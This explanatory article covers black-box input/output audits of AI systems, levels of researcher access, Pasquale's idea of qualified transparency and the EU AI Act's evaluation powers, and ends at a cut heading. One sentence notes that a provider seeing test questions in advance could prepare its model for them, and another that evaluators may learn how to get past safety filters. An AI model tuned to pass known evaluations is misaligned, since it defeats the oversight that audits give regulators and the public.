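# Qualified transparency and input/output audits of AI systems by public-interest researchers

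## What an input/output audit is and what access it needs

In an input/output audit, the auditor sends an automated system chosen inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions from the pattern, without seeing the system's code or data. The system might be a search engine, a video feed, a program that ranks job applicants or a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Academics, journalists and campaign groups use the method because the companies behind these systems rarely give outsiders more access. When a company or a law does grant more, it is usually to selected people and on conditions such as confidentiality. This restricted disclosure is called qualified transparency.

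*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known experiment of this type, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names.

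Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, applied the idea to software after she searched for her own name on Google in 2012 and found an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. Sweeney collected the ads that Google showed for over 2,000 real people's names, and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name probably belonged to a Black person. Metaxa, Park and colleagues point out in a later guide, *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), that the cause remained uncertain. The outputs alone could not show whether advertisers had targeted Black-sounding names on purpose or Google's software had learned which wording drew more clicks for which names.

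The finding appeared only in aggregate, because one arrest ad beside one name is just an anecdote. This is a large part of how an audit differs from ordinary software testing, where each test case passes or fails by itself. Another difference is that the auditor often works without the company's consent. The early housing studies estimated discrimination across many landlords, whereas an audit of a search engine usually singles out one named company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition".

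### The steps of an audit

An auditor chooses a question, builds the inputs, queries the system, records the answers, scores them, tests whether chance could explain the pattern, and reports the results. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok, illustrates these steps. The audit started from a rule in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, that forbids platforms to show minors ads based on profiling. The rule covers only ads that the platform itself is paid to show, so it excludes influencers' paid endorsements. The researchers asked whether TikTok matched either kind of advertising to teenagers' interests.

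The researchers created pairs of fake accounts as inputs. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, interest and German location, because any other difference could also have explained the results. The researchers used each account for a day to search for, watch, like and bookmark videos about its interest, so that TikTok would recommend more of them. They then queried the feed for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, running both accounts in a pair at the same time and recording every video, including those the accounts skipped. There is no public record of what the feed showed to whom, so auditors cannot recover anything they fail to save at this stage.

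Because scoring 7,095 videos by hand was impractical, the researchers used an AI model to sort them into paid ads, labelled endorsements, unlabelled endorsements and ordinary content. Two of the researchers checked 113 of the model's classifications, and their judgments of ad type matched the model's in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases. The errors were spread about evenly across the categories, which matters because errors concentrated in one category can create a false gap in the results. The team dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because they received so much AI-generated satire and Pakistani political news, which was hard for both the model and humans to classify.

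Beauty ads also reach people with no interest in beauty, so an ad can match an account's interest by chance. To test for this, the researchers compared the share of ads that matched an account's interest with the share of ads on the same topic that reached accounts of the same age with other interests. Among ads shown to minors, formal ads showed no sign of profiling but endorsements did, with an effect five to eight times as strong as for formal ads shown to adults. However, the 1,346 ads came from only six accounts, and the significance test treated each ad as a separate observation, so the evidence is stronger for those six feeds than for teenagers in general.

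The report should let someone else repeat the work. Solarova and colleagues, for example, published their analysis code and offer the data to researchers on request. Repeating an audit can still be difficult. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes roughly nine person-months of work to reproduce earlier studies of the platform, and reports that the situation had changed significantly in three years. An audit soon loses much of its value if its report doesn't give the date and, where possible, the model version.

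### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues sorted audits into five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they did and saw, or collect search histories that users agree to share.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests and saves the results.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts.
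- In a crowdsourced audit, real people, hired or volunteering, carry out set tasks on the platform and hand over the results.

The input/output designs are scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing. A code audit is not one because researchers examine the system's internals, and a user survey is not one because users choose the inputs.

Each method has a weakness. Scraping suits public pages. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) queried Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months and needed no accounts, because everyone can see that feed. But a scraper that only collects what is there varies nothing, so it has trouble showing cause. Sock puppets let the auditor vary one trait at a time, but they feed the platform false data and very often break its terms of service. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, largely because a paid human with a genuine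 account is less likely to break the rules against automated use. Crowdsourcing also captures what real people see, and *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used it to measure election misinformation in actual users' YouTube searches and recommendations. Its weakness is that recruiting participants costs money.

Researchers have most often used scraping. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits, of which 30 used scraping, 16 used crowdsourcing, 12 used sock puppets and 4 were code audits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses the sock puppet design with AI agents acting as the users. It separates a user's attributes from their behaviour so that an auditor can vary one without the other.

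The 2014 scheme predates chatbots and fits them loosely. An auditor who sends prompts to a language model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program query another) works much like a scraper. But the auditor can vary the inputs as freely as Bertrand and Mullainathan varied their résumés, so the old objection that scraping cannot show causation does not apply.

### Levels of access

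Audits differ in their design, which is what the auditor does, and separately in how much the auditor may see. This access ranges from the product that anyone can use to the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The app or website, as a user meets it | What do people see? Do matched users get different results? | Small effects, if the service limits queries |
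| API | Automated queries to the model | Does changing one detail of an input change the answer, and how often? | How the finished product's own instructions, search tools and filters alter the answers |
| Researcher account | Extras such as higher limits, a fixed model version or a version without safety filters | Do the results repeat? What can the model do once the filters are off? | What happened to real users |
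| Internal logs | Past queries and answers, the operator's standing instructions, records of the tools the system used | What did the system do in a given case, and to how many people? | Why the model responded as it did |
| Weights and code | The model's internals and the software around it | Which mechanism produced the behaviour? Does the model have abilities that ordinary prompts fail to bring out? | What the developers intended, without documents or interviews |

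The public product, the API and most researcher accounts offer only black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this much. The same training data can yield many different models, depending on the developer's settings and methods, so an auditor who has read all the data still has to query the finished system to learn how it treats an applicant. They compare this to crash-testing a car, where weight access would add the right to inspect every part. A black-box test also works unchanged on a rival's model or on next year's version, and the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen.

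Code alone can be insufficient for a similar reason. The social network X voluntarily published the software behind its feed, about 615,000 lines. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back through the code. At 13 points they could go no further because the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. These gaps were concentrated in the parts that filter and rank posts. Bekavac and Mayer still make a fair case for examining code, since outputs can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why. Of 176 audit studies in a 2025 review, only one had examined source code. Cen and Alur give an example of what the others may miss. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which pushed emotional posts up the feed. The public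 learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An outside tester might have noticed angrier feeds, but would have needed access to the formula to find the exact weight.

How much access an audit needs depends on the question being studied. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, accepts that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination. Commenters told the agency that judging the harm from deliberate misuse of a large language model may require much more access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues go further in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

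Researchers do not agree on what to call access that falls between black-box and white-box. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to logs, standing instructions and tool records, without any internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies logs, source code and training data as "outside-the-box" material. An agreement that offers a researcher "grey-box access" therefore guarantees little unless it lists the items included. It should also state the length of the test period, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats as part of access, since evaluators with only a few days cannot repair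 and rerun a faulty test.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer screens job applications with a language model, and an auditor wants to know whether the applicant's name affects the result. The auditor writes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each, identical except for the name. The auditor then runs all 2,000 copies through the model, and the answers fall into four groups.

| | Second name recommended | Second name not recommended |
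|---|---|---|
| First name recommended | 600 pairs | 65 pairs |
| First name not recommended | 35 pairs | 300 pairs |

The model recommended the first name 665 times out of 1,000 and the second name 635 times out of 1,000, a gap of 3 percentage points.

Chance could in principle explain this result. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so some pairs would split even if the name had no influence. Only the 100 pairs that split help to show which name the model favours, because both copies got the same answer in the other 900. If the name made no difference, each split would be like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 50 on each side. The actual split was 65 to 35.

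McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, measures how surprising that is. As Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set it out, the auditor squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 900 / 100 = 9

When there is no real difference, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only one time in twenty. It reaches 9 about three times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation here.

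The auditor also wants to know how large the effect is. The standard error of the gap is √(100 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000, or just under 1 percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gap, from 1.05 to 4.95, or about 1 to 5 points. The name very probably matters, but its effect may be small or moderate.

Pairing the applications made the result much stronger evidence that the name mattered. If the auditor had sent 1,000 applications under the first name and 1,000 unrelated ones under the second, differences between the candidates would have added noise. A gap at least as large as the one between 66.5% and 63.5% would then turn up by chance about 16% of the time, even if the name had no effect.

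Now let the auditor complete only 200 pairs, with everything else in proportion: both names recommended in 120 pairs, neither in 60, only the first in 13 and only the second in 7. The gap is 6 in 200, which is again 3 points. But the statistic has shrunk:

(13 − 7)² / (13 + 7) = 36 / 20 = 1.8

That is well below 3.84. A fair model would produce a split at least this uneven roughly 18% of the time by the same approximation, and 19% by the "mid-*p*" version of the test, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend. The 95% interval now runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, which includes no bias, a slight bias towards the second name, and a bias towards the first name more than twice the measured gap.

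The model is the same in both audits. If its true rates are those in the table, an audit of 1,000 pairs will reach statistical significance about 85% of the time, and an audit of 200 pairs about 27% of the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor needs about 870 pairs, or 1,740 queries. Detecting a gap of 1 point, with the same share of split pairs, would require about 7,850 pairs, or 15,700 queries. On a service that allowed 100 queries a day, the 1,740 queries would take two and a half weeks and the 15,700 more than five months, by which time the company might well have replaced the model.

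Query limits and closed accounts restrict what an audit can detect. Charnock and colleagues say that rate limits on commercially available models may prevent statistically significant results. A company that closes an auditor's account partway through a test, whatever its motive, can also leave the auditor with too little data for a significant result. Terms of service often forbid automated requests, and before 2014 a lawyer advised one of Sandvig's co-authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A 2021 Supreme Court decision may have narrowed that law, but according to NTIA it did not fully dispel researchers' fears.

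A statistically insignificant result does not show that a system complies, though it is easy to misread that way. Cen and Alur compare the choice of starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor must presume that the system complies, thin evidence favours the company, which has no incentive to supply more. If the auditor must presume that it does not comply, the company has an incentive to supply more evidence. Suppose a rule allowed a gap of up to 5 points and required the company to show that its model stayed below it. The 1,000-pair audit would clear the model at the usual 5% error rate. The 200-pair audit would not, because its data are still quite compatible with a gap above 5 points, so it cannot show either that the model complies or that it doesn't.

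More queries do not solve every statistical problem. An auditor who tests twenty pairs of names at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one false positive even from a perfectly fair model, and needs a stricter threshold or a fresh sample to confirm any disparity found.

### Public-interest researchers and the interests at stake

A public-interest researcher is an academic, journalist or civil society investigator who studies a system for the public's benefit rather than for its maker or a competitor. Purpose and independence matter more than a university post. In 2014, a journalist at *The Atlantic* conducted a scraping audit by querying Netflix's web addresses, and found 76,897 micro-genres of film. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it neither employs nor hires.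 Journalists and non-profits are third parties as long as the company they examine is not paying them. A regulator's inspectors are also third parties, but they have legal powers that a public-interest researcher lacks.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. An academic may hold a grant from the company under study, and a campaign group may have settled its view before running the first query. These are reasons for a company or regulator to ask who is applying before granting access beyond the public product, though neither makes the results wrong.

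Access can threaten trade secrets, privacy and security. Trade secrets can be at risk even without access to a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its size and architecture. The privacy risk comes mostly from data about people. In NTIA's example, an auditor checking a lending system for discrimination may need personal details of loan applicants, and chatbot logs can contain anything users typed. Security is at risk because attackers could use what an evaluator learns, such as how to get past a model's safety filters. By 2014, Reddit had published all of its ranking code except one part, which it kept secret so that spammers could not exploit it.

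Black-box queries put the least strain on all three, which is one of Cen and Alur's arguments for making them the minimum level of access. If a company grants deeper access, it can let evaluators test a model's internals through an API that doesn't expose the weights, require them to keep what they learn confidential, or give them temporary accounts. Sandvig and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale to place algorithms in escrow with trusted experts. They thought the idea was noble but doubted it would work, because even an expert can seldom tell what a complicated algorithm will do just by reading it, without running data through it.

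## Pasquale's proposal for qualified transparency and its use in the EU AI Act

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, proposed qualified transparency in *Beyond Innovation and Competition* (2010). He argued that a trusted body, but not the general public, should be able to see how Google ranked websites and how internet providers managed traffic. His reasoning also applies to almost any other secret system that sorts people or information. The EU's AI Act now gives regulators powers much like those he proposed.

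### The argument of 2010

Pasquale began with the influence of search engines and of "carriers", his word for internet service providers. The search results for someone's name can improve or damage that person's reputation. He compared a search engine to a cultural voting booth, because it uses the searches and links of millions of people to rank pages by importance. Manipulating the rankings would therefore harm reputations and public debate as well as sales.

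Users are badly placed to notice rigging. Few people can tell that a site has become slower or slipped a few places in the rankings, though everyone notices when a connection drops. The American cable company Comcast secretly interfered with file-sharing by sending fake data packets that appeared to come from its own customers. One disgruntled customer discovered this after six weeks of testing that resembled an input/output audit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated only after months of digging by an engineer and reporters.

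Users also often have no reason to check how a search engine ranks results. Someone who would be happy with any of ten shoe shops loses nothing if the search engine quietly places one of them far down the list. Only the shop loses, and it knows less and less about what its customers see because results are increasingly personalised.

Market-minded scholars answered that dissatisfied users would switch to a competitor. Pasquale replied that search is a "credence good", one whose quality customers struggle to judge even after using it, like legal advice, so users who cannot tell that their results are slanted have no reason to leave. He was willing to rely on competition where a company was a purely economic force, its users had a strong voice and its rivals were genuine, but he thought search engines and carriers met none of these conditions. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* (2013), he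 added that the complaints against Google came mostly from businesses that wanted to be found, which could not switch because they had to appear where people were searching.

The claim that rivals are weak is the part of the argument most vulnerable to changes in the market. New competitors would give users more alternatives but would not make it easier to know when to switch.

Pasquale concluded that somebody had to be able to inspect how search engines rank results. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, had advised search engines to separate paid results clearly from unpaid ones, but it did not follow up with systematic monitoring. Pasquale objected that an agency cannot recognise a disguised advertisement unless it knows how the search engine picks its ordinary results. He wanted monitoring in real time because companies may not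 keep the relevant data until a dispute arises.

Pasquale also expected little from lawsuits. Dan Savage ran a website, Sourcetool, that depended on visitors from Google, which stopped favouring the site in 2006. Google told him his page was low quality. He spent several hundred thousand dollars on changes, including some that Google had suggested, but saw no improvement. A court then dismissed his company's antitrust suit because of a contract clause about where it could sue. In an earlier case, a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's rankings as opinions with full constitutional protection because nobody could prove a ranking false.

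### Why the transparency should be "qualified"

One of Pasquale's two reasons for not simply publishing everything was to protect the company's intellectual property. He compared search engines with Halliburton, an oil services company that kept its extraction methods secret while critics feared for the water supply. The state might destroy the value of such a method by publishing it, but it could at least compensate the company.

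Pasquale's other reason for limiting disclosure was that people could game the system. Spammers who knew Google's formula could push their clients' pages to the top of the results. This would harm everyone who used the search engine, and money would not repair that harm. The US tax authority keeps its "audit flags" secret for the same reason.

Google's defenders went further and used gaming to justify complete secrecy. Some presented ranking as a science, a neutral measurement that outsiders would only spoil. Pasquale replied that website owners, unlike the molecules a physicist studies, change their behaviour in response to published findings, and that a ranking expresses values as well as measurements. Others accepted that search is a game but held that anyone who follows the rules can win. Google publishes guidelines for website owners, so it evidently tolerates some attempts to influence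 the results. Pasquale thought that luck was acceptable in Monopoly but should not decide where a business appears in a search for its own trademark.

Neither defence justifies hiding the formula from everyone. Spammers could game it and competitors could copy it, but an inspector bound to secrecy can examine it without exposing it to either group, provided that the secrecy holds.

Trade secrecy has since become the usual legal protection for AI systems, too. Söderlund (2025) explains in *High-risk AI transparency?* that AI systems often fit poorly under patent law, which requires novelty and an inventive step, or copyright law, which requires creativity. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection can last forever, and it can hide unrepresentative data, programming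 errors or the unauthorised collection of personal information.

Pasquale illustrates the harm of this secrecy with a disputed congressional election in Florida. Electronic voting machines had failed to record a vote in that race on about 18,000 ballots. The manufacturer invoked its trade secrets, nobody in the lawsuit could examine the machines or their software, and the case ended without an explanation for the missing votes.

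### Who would do the looking

When a lawsuit involves secrets, a judge can appoint a "special master", a disinterested expert who hears the confidential information and reports only conclusions. But a special master serves in only one dispute, and Pasquale thought it made little sense for each court to learn Google's methods from scratch.

Pasquale also pointed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret US surveillance. He argued that if judges could handle national security material in a controlled setting, a similar body could handle a ranking formula. In 2013 he explained that he and a co-author had first used this example to show how much they respected trade secrets. The example shows that an institution can keep a secret, but it is less reassuring about whether outsiders can tell if the institution does its job, because the court also works in secret.

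The French data protection authority, CNIL, was a closer model. Its officers could enter business premises between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. to inspect how a company processed personal data, and companies had to answer CNIL's requests for information. CNIL could act before anyone sued, and it had already demanded data from Google about the wireless networks that Google's Street View cars had recorded.

Pasquale proposed an Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council to assist the FTC and the FCC. Its lawyers, engineers and programmers would investigate complaints and publish reports on suspect practices without revealing the secrets behind them. The council could hold confidential material under strict safeguards, or its experts could study the material in "reading rooms" without taking copies. If the council failed to settle a complaint, it could refer the matter to one of the agencies. He took the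 idea of referral from the advertising industry's voluntary complaints body, whose recommendations companies followed more than 95% of the time, partly because the FTC backed it.

Pasquale declined to say whether the council should be public or private. Either way, the 2010 proposal gave journalists and academics no access of their own, so they would have learned only what the council chose to publish.

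### What *The Black Box Society* added

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Pasquale extended the argument to credit scoring and finance, and divided secrecy into three kinds. "Real" secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a lock or password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep information confidential, such as a bank employee's duty not to reveal a customer's balance. Obfuscation is deliberate concealment after secrecy has failed, as when a company answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents.

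Obfuscation is a problem for the 2010 proposal, because an inspector with complete access can still be overwhelmed by the volume of documents. Pasquale later called transparency an "interim step on the road to intelligibility". He wanted regulators to limit complexity where companies respond to disclosure rules by making their dealings more complicated without much gain in efficiency. He admitted that his reforms would cost money and slow things down.

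Pasquale also put more weight on penalties. The FTC had advertised a $22.5 million fine against Google as a record, and he calculated that Google earned that sum in about four hours. In an interview with Lawrence Joseph, *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2014), he went beyond inspection and argued for alternatives such as public search engines and public credit scores.

### Objections and replies

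Writing about voting machines in 2007, the legal scholar David Levine had already called it "dubious" that a body run or chosen by the government could adequately protect the public. State agencies had sided with secrecy before, and an escrow arrangement is useless if its trustee does not act for the people it is meant to serve. Pasquale quoted this objection in a footnote and conceded that any proposal like his would have to address it. A private council would not easily solve the problem, since it would need funding, and the companies under review are an obvious source.

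The FTC's investigation of Google tested this worry in practice. Competitors had complained that Google favoured its own services in search results. By 2012, after gathering data from the company, FTC staff had reportedly written a memo of over 100 pages recommending legal action. In January 2013, after 20 months, the commissioners dropped nearly all of the search case. Their statement covered the alleged bias in barely two pages. They concluded that the ranking changes had mostly improved Google's results, but gave no details of the evidence, tests or standards behind that conclusion. Pasquale complained that "a black box investigation exonerated a black box search engine".

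Pasquale explained that the FTC had never looked properly. It had made little effort to hire technical experts, and when its chief economist said that the agency "kick[ed] the tires hard", Pasquale answered that a buyer kicks the tyres when he cannot look under the bonnet. That may be right, but it does not answer Levine's objection, because a panel of excellent engineers could also reach a decision behind closed doors and explain it in two pages. The better remedy is to require the body to disclose what it tested, how, and against what standard, which it can usually do without publishing the formula. Even Project DISCO, an industry-backed blog that disputes critics' account of the Google investigation, supports more openness from US antitrust agencies when they close a case.

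Söderlund contrasts the FTC's decision with that of the European Commission, which investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. The two regulators reached opposite conclusions about much the same conduct, but this is weak evidence that the Commission saw more, because European competition law also differs from American law.

Industry objected that inspection would be too slow. After the Microsoft antitrust case, the parties set up a technical committee to understand how Microsoft made its decisions. Two consultants whose clients included Google noted that the committee's staff had grown from three people to 40. A lawyer for Google told the US Senate that the company changed its algorithm 500 times a year, too quickly for any committee to keep up.

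Pasquale replied that Google already tested and documented those changes. A reviewer would need to examine only the few factors behind a particular site's sudden fall in the rankings, and neither the complainant nor the public would have to see them. He also noted that US law already required credit-rating agencies to disclose their reasons for material changes in method. His argument is convincing for a complaint about one website, but less so for a slow drift across millions of results or for a model whose behaviour does not come from a short list of adjustable factors.

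In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system does not necessarily mean knowing how it works or being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. An algorithm works together with the people who design and use it, so an inspector has to understand more than its code. Sandvig and colleagues doubted Pasquale's escrow idea for a related reason.

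Pasquale's discussion of intelligibility in 2015 partly concedes this objection, although *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, a review essay in boundary 2, still finds traces of transparency as a guiding ideal in the book. A practical reply is to give inspectors more than code. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski has proposed a board of technical experts who could see the source code and training data and also interview the data scientists. Inspectors who can run the system on inputs they choose do not have to deduce its behaviour from the code. None of this guarantees understanding, but the objection applies more strongly to inspections limited to reading code than to those that allow testing.

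### From officials to journalists and civil society

Other writers soon proposed a wider range of inspectors. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, described in 2014 how reporters could investigate algorithms by reverse engineering them, which means working out how a system operates from its behaviour. According to Söderlund, he also suggested an outside auditor who would hold the secrets in escrow. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale considered whether NGOs and civil society organisations could review a machine-learning system's accuracy, bias and integrity.

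Under these proposals, an escrow auditor or a reviewing NGO needs someone to grant it access, while a reporter can reverse engineer a system from its outputs without such a grant. EU trade secrets law lists reverse engineering among the lawful ways to learn a secret, but terms of service may still prohibit it. Pasquale noted in 2013 that anyone who tried to decode Google's rankings with mass queries would breach its terms of service, and that Google could easily detect and stop them.

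In Nesta's *Law Professor Frank Pasquale Q&A*, Pasquale describes algorithmic accountability as a movement that brings together social scientists, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), a set of recommendations for US agencies, combines this view with his earlier focus on regulators. It calls for agencies to probe black boxes "with full system access" and to involve journalists, academics and civil society in their monitoring. It also recommends forbidding companies from evading, discouraging or corrupting black-box tests. Such a ban would help outside auditors even if agencies never shared confidential files with them. Involvement alone guarantees them less, because an agency can consult a journalist without sharing any evidence.

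### The access powers in the AI Act

Söderlund argues that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts qualified transparency into law. The Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, welfare, policing or medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The Act lets several bodies demand information, but not all of them are entitled to the same information.

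| Who | For which systems | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | High-risk systems | The documentation that the Act requires, the data used for training and testing, and source code as a last resort |
| Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection regulators | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | The documentation. They can also ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests |
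| Notified bodies, which are accredited assessors | High-risk systems whose makers need or choose an outside assessment | Largely the same documentation and data, and the power to run tests, but no source code |
| The European Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models | Documentation, further information, and access through an API or other technical means, including source code |
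| Academics, journalists and campaign groups | None | No access rights of their own |

Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, which are national product safety regulators, first examine a system's documentation and data. They can request source code, with reasons, only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and tests based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient. An authority could therefore use an input/output audit to settle a question about unequal treatment without examining the source code.

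Article 78 makes this transparency "qualified" by requiring the authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, explicitly including source code. Söderlund points out that this avoids the usual argument over whether something is a trade secret, because the company must give the regulator what it needs either way, and the regulator must then keep it confidential. EU trade secrets law permits this because it exempts disclosures to public authorities that other laws require in the public interest.

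The Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see source code. Söderlund suggests that lawmakers removed this access because AI companies doubted that these assessors could keep secrets. If so, an academic or journalist who wants the same access can expect at least as much resistance.

Article 92 covers general-purpose models and comes closest to the council that Pasquale wanted. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. When these experts test a model through an API, they are conducting a legally enforceable input/output audit.

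Söderlund expects the weaknesses to be in enforcement. Regulators with the power to inspect a system can still decide not to use it. Once the relevant technical standards exist, makers of most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and welfare can assess their own compliance, without a notified body. National authorities will also need scarce experts, and governments have already underfunded the regulators that enforce European privacy law. Pasquale has moved beyond inspection and argues, with Gianclaudio Malgieri, that high-risk systems should need a licence before they go on sale, because compensation afterwards cannot make up for some harms.

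The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 74 gives regulators a right to documents about these systems, but most makers do not have to produce those documents until the duties apply.

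### The 2026 rules on evaluating models

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect sooner, on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). From that day, it could fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

Article 92 left the details to an implementing regulation, and the Commission consulted on a draft in the spring. The draft listed model weights and hosting infrastructure alongside APIs and source code, which would have given evaluators much more than black-box access. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that providers would have to grant "timely and effective access", and that the Commission would choose independent experts through an open selection.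 The draft also allowed safeguards for the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. These can protect the evaluators as well as the company, since a provider that sees the test questions in advance could prepare its model for them.

The law firm CMS described the access as extensive and advised model providers to consider sending comments. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the initiative in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

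The final regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means of access, the selection of experts, the protection of confidential information and the steps that lead to a fine. A provider facing a fine can respond in writing to the preliminary findings, and rules govern access to the file. In the regulation's recitals, the European Commission says that it must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access to ensure legal certainty and proportionality. With these specified, a provider knows what it has to open, and an evaluator can rely on more than a general promise of cooperation.

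Staffing may limit what the Commission can do with these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. Microsoft's technical committee had needed 40 people for one company. Appointed experts could add to the unit's capacity. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the AI Office held on how to judge these experts' qualifications and independence.

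*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Questioning a company is a much lighter step than testing its model, so there is little evidence here yet of how well the access powers work.

### The gap for researchers

Public-interest researchers have none of these powers. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a route to platform data, and found that the AI Act offers researchers and civil society no equivalent. The 2026 regulation does not provide one either, because it covers evaluations by the Commission and the experts it appoints.

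Hartmann and colleagues think this matters because other auditors have weaknesses that independent researchers do not. A company's own staff are not independent of it. Paid consultants want to keep their clients, which can lead to "audit washing", where an audit serves mainly to make the client look good. Staff and consultants also tend to check a system against a set of requirements, whereas researchers and campaign groups more often look for a particular harm that the requirements don't cover. Regulators are independent, but there are few of them, and Söderlund's worries about money and expertise apply to them.

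The gap is wider for systems that the public cannot query. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and ask it questions, subject to its terms of service, but a welfare office's fraud-scoring system has no public version. Hartmann and colleagues cite Rotterdam's system, which frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters. Outsiders who want to study such a system depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it, and sometimes see only documents.

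Every extra person with access to source code or personal data could leak it, and a government cannot easily supervise thousands of researchers. These are reasonable concerns, but they mainly count against giving everyone the deepest access. They do not justify barring an approved academic from sending test cases to a high-risk system through a controlled API, which would reveal far less than the code. Hartmann and colleagues agree with Casper and colleagues that such black-box access is insufficient, and call for amendments that would give outside auditors access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

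For now, outsiders can formally take part mainly as advisers or appointed experts. In November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views. An academic could also apply to become one of the Commission's independent experts, and might then see more of a model than any outside audit would reveal. But the expert would be working on the Commission's questions, and Article 78's confidentiality rules would apply to publishing the answers.

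## Outside tests of hiring recommendations and of news answers

Without special permission from AI companies, journalists and researchers have tested whether language models treat job applicants equally and whether chatbots answer questions about the news accurately. They saw only the answers, and for the hiring tests they had to use general-purpose models instead of the products employers buy.

### Bloomberg's résumé test

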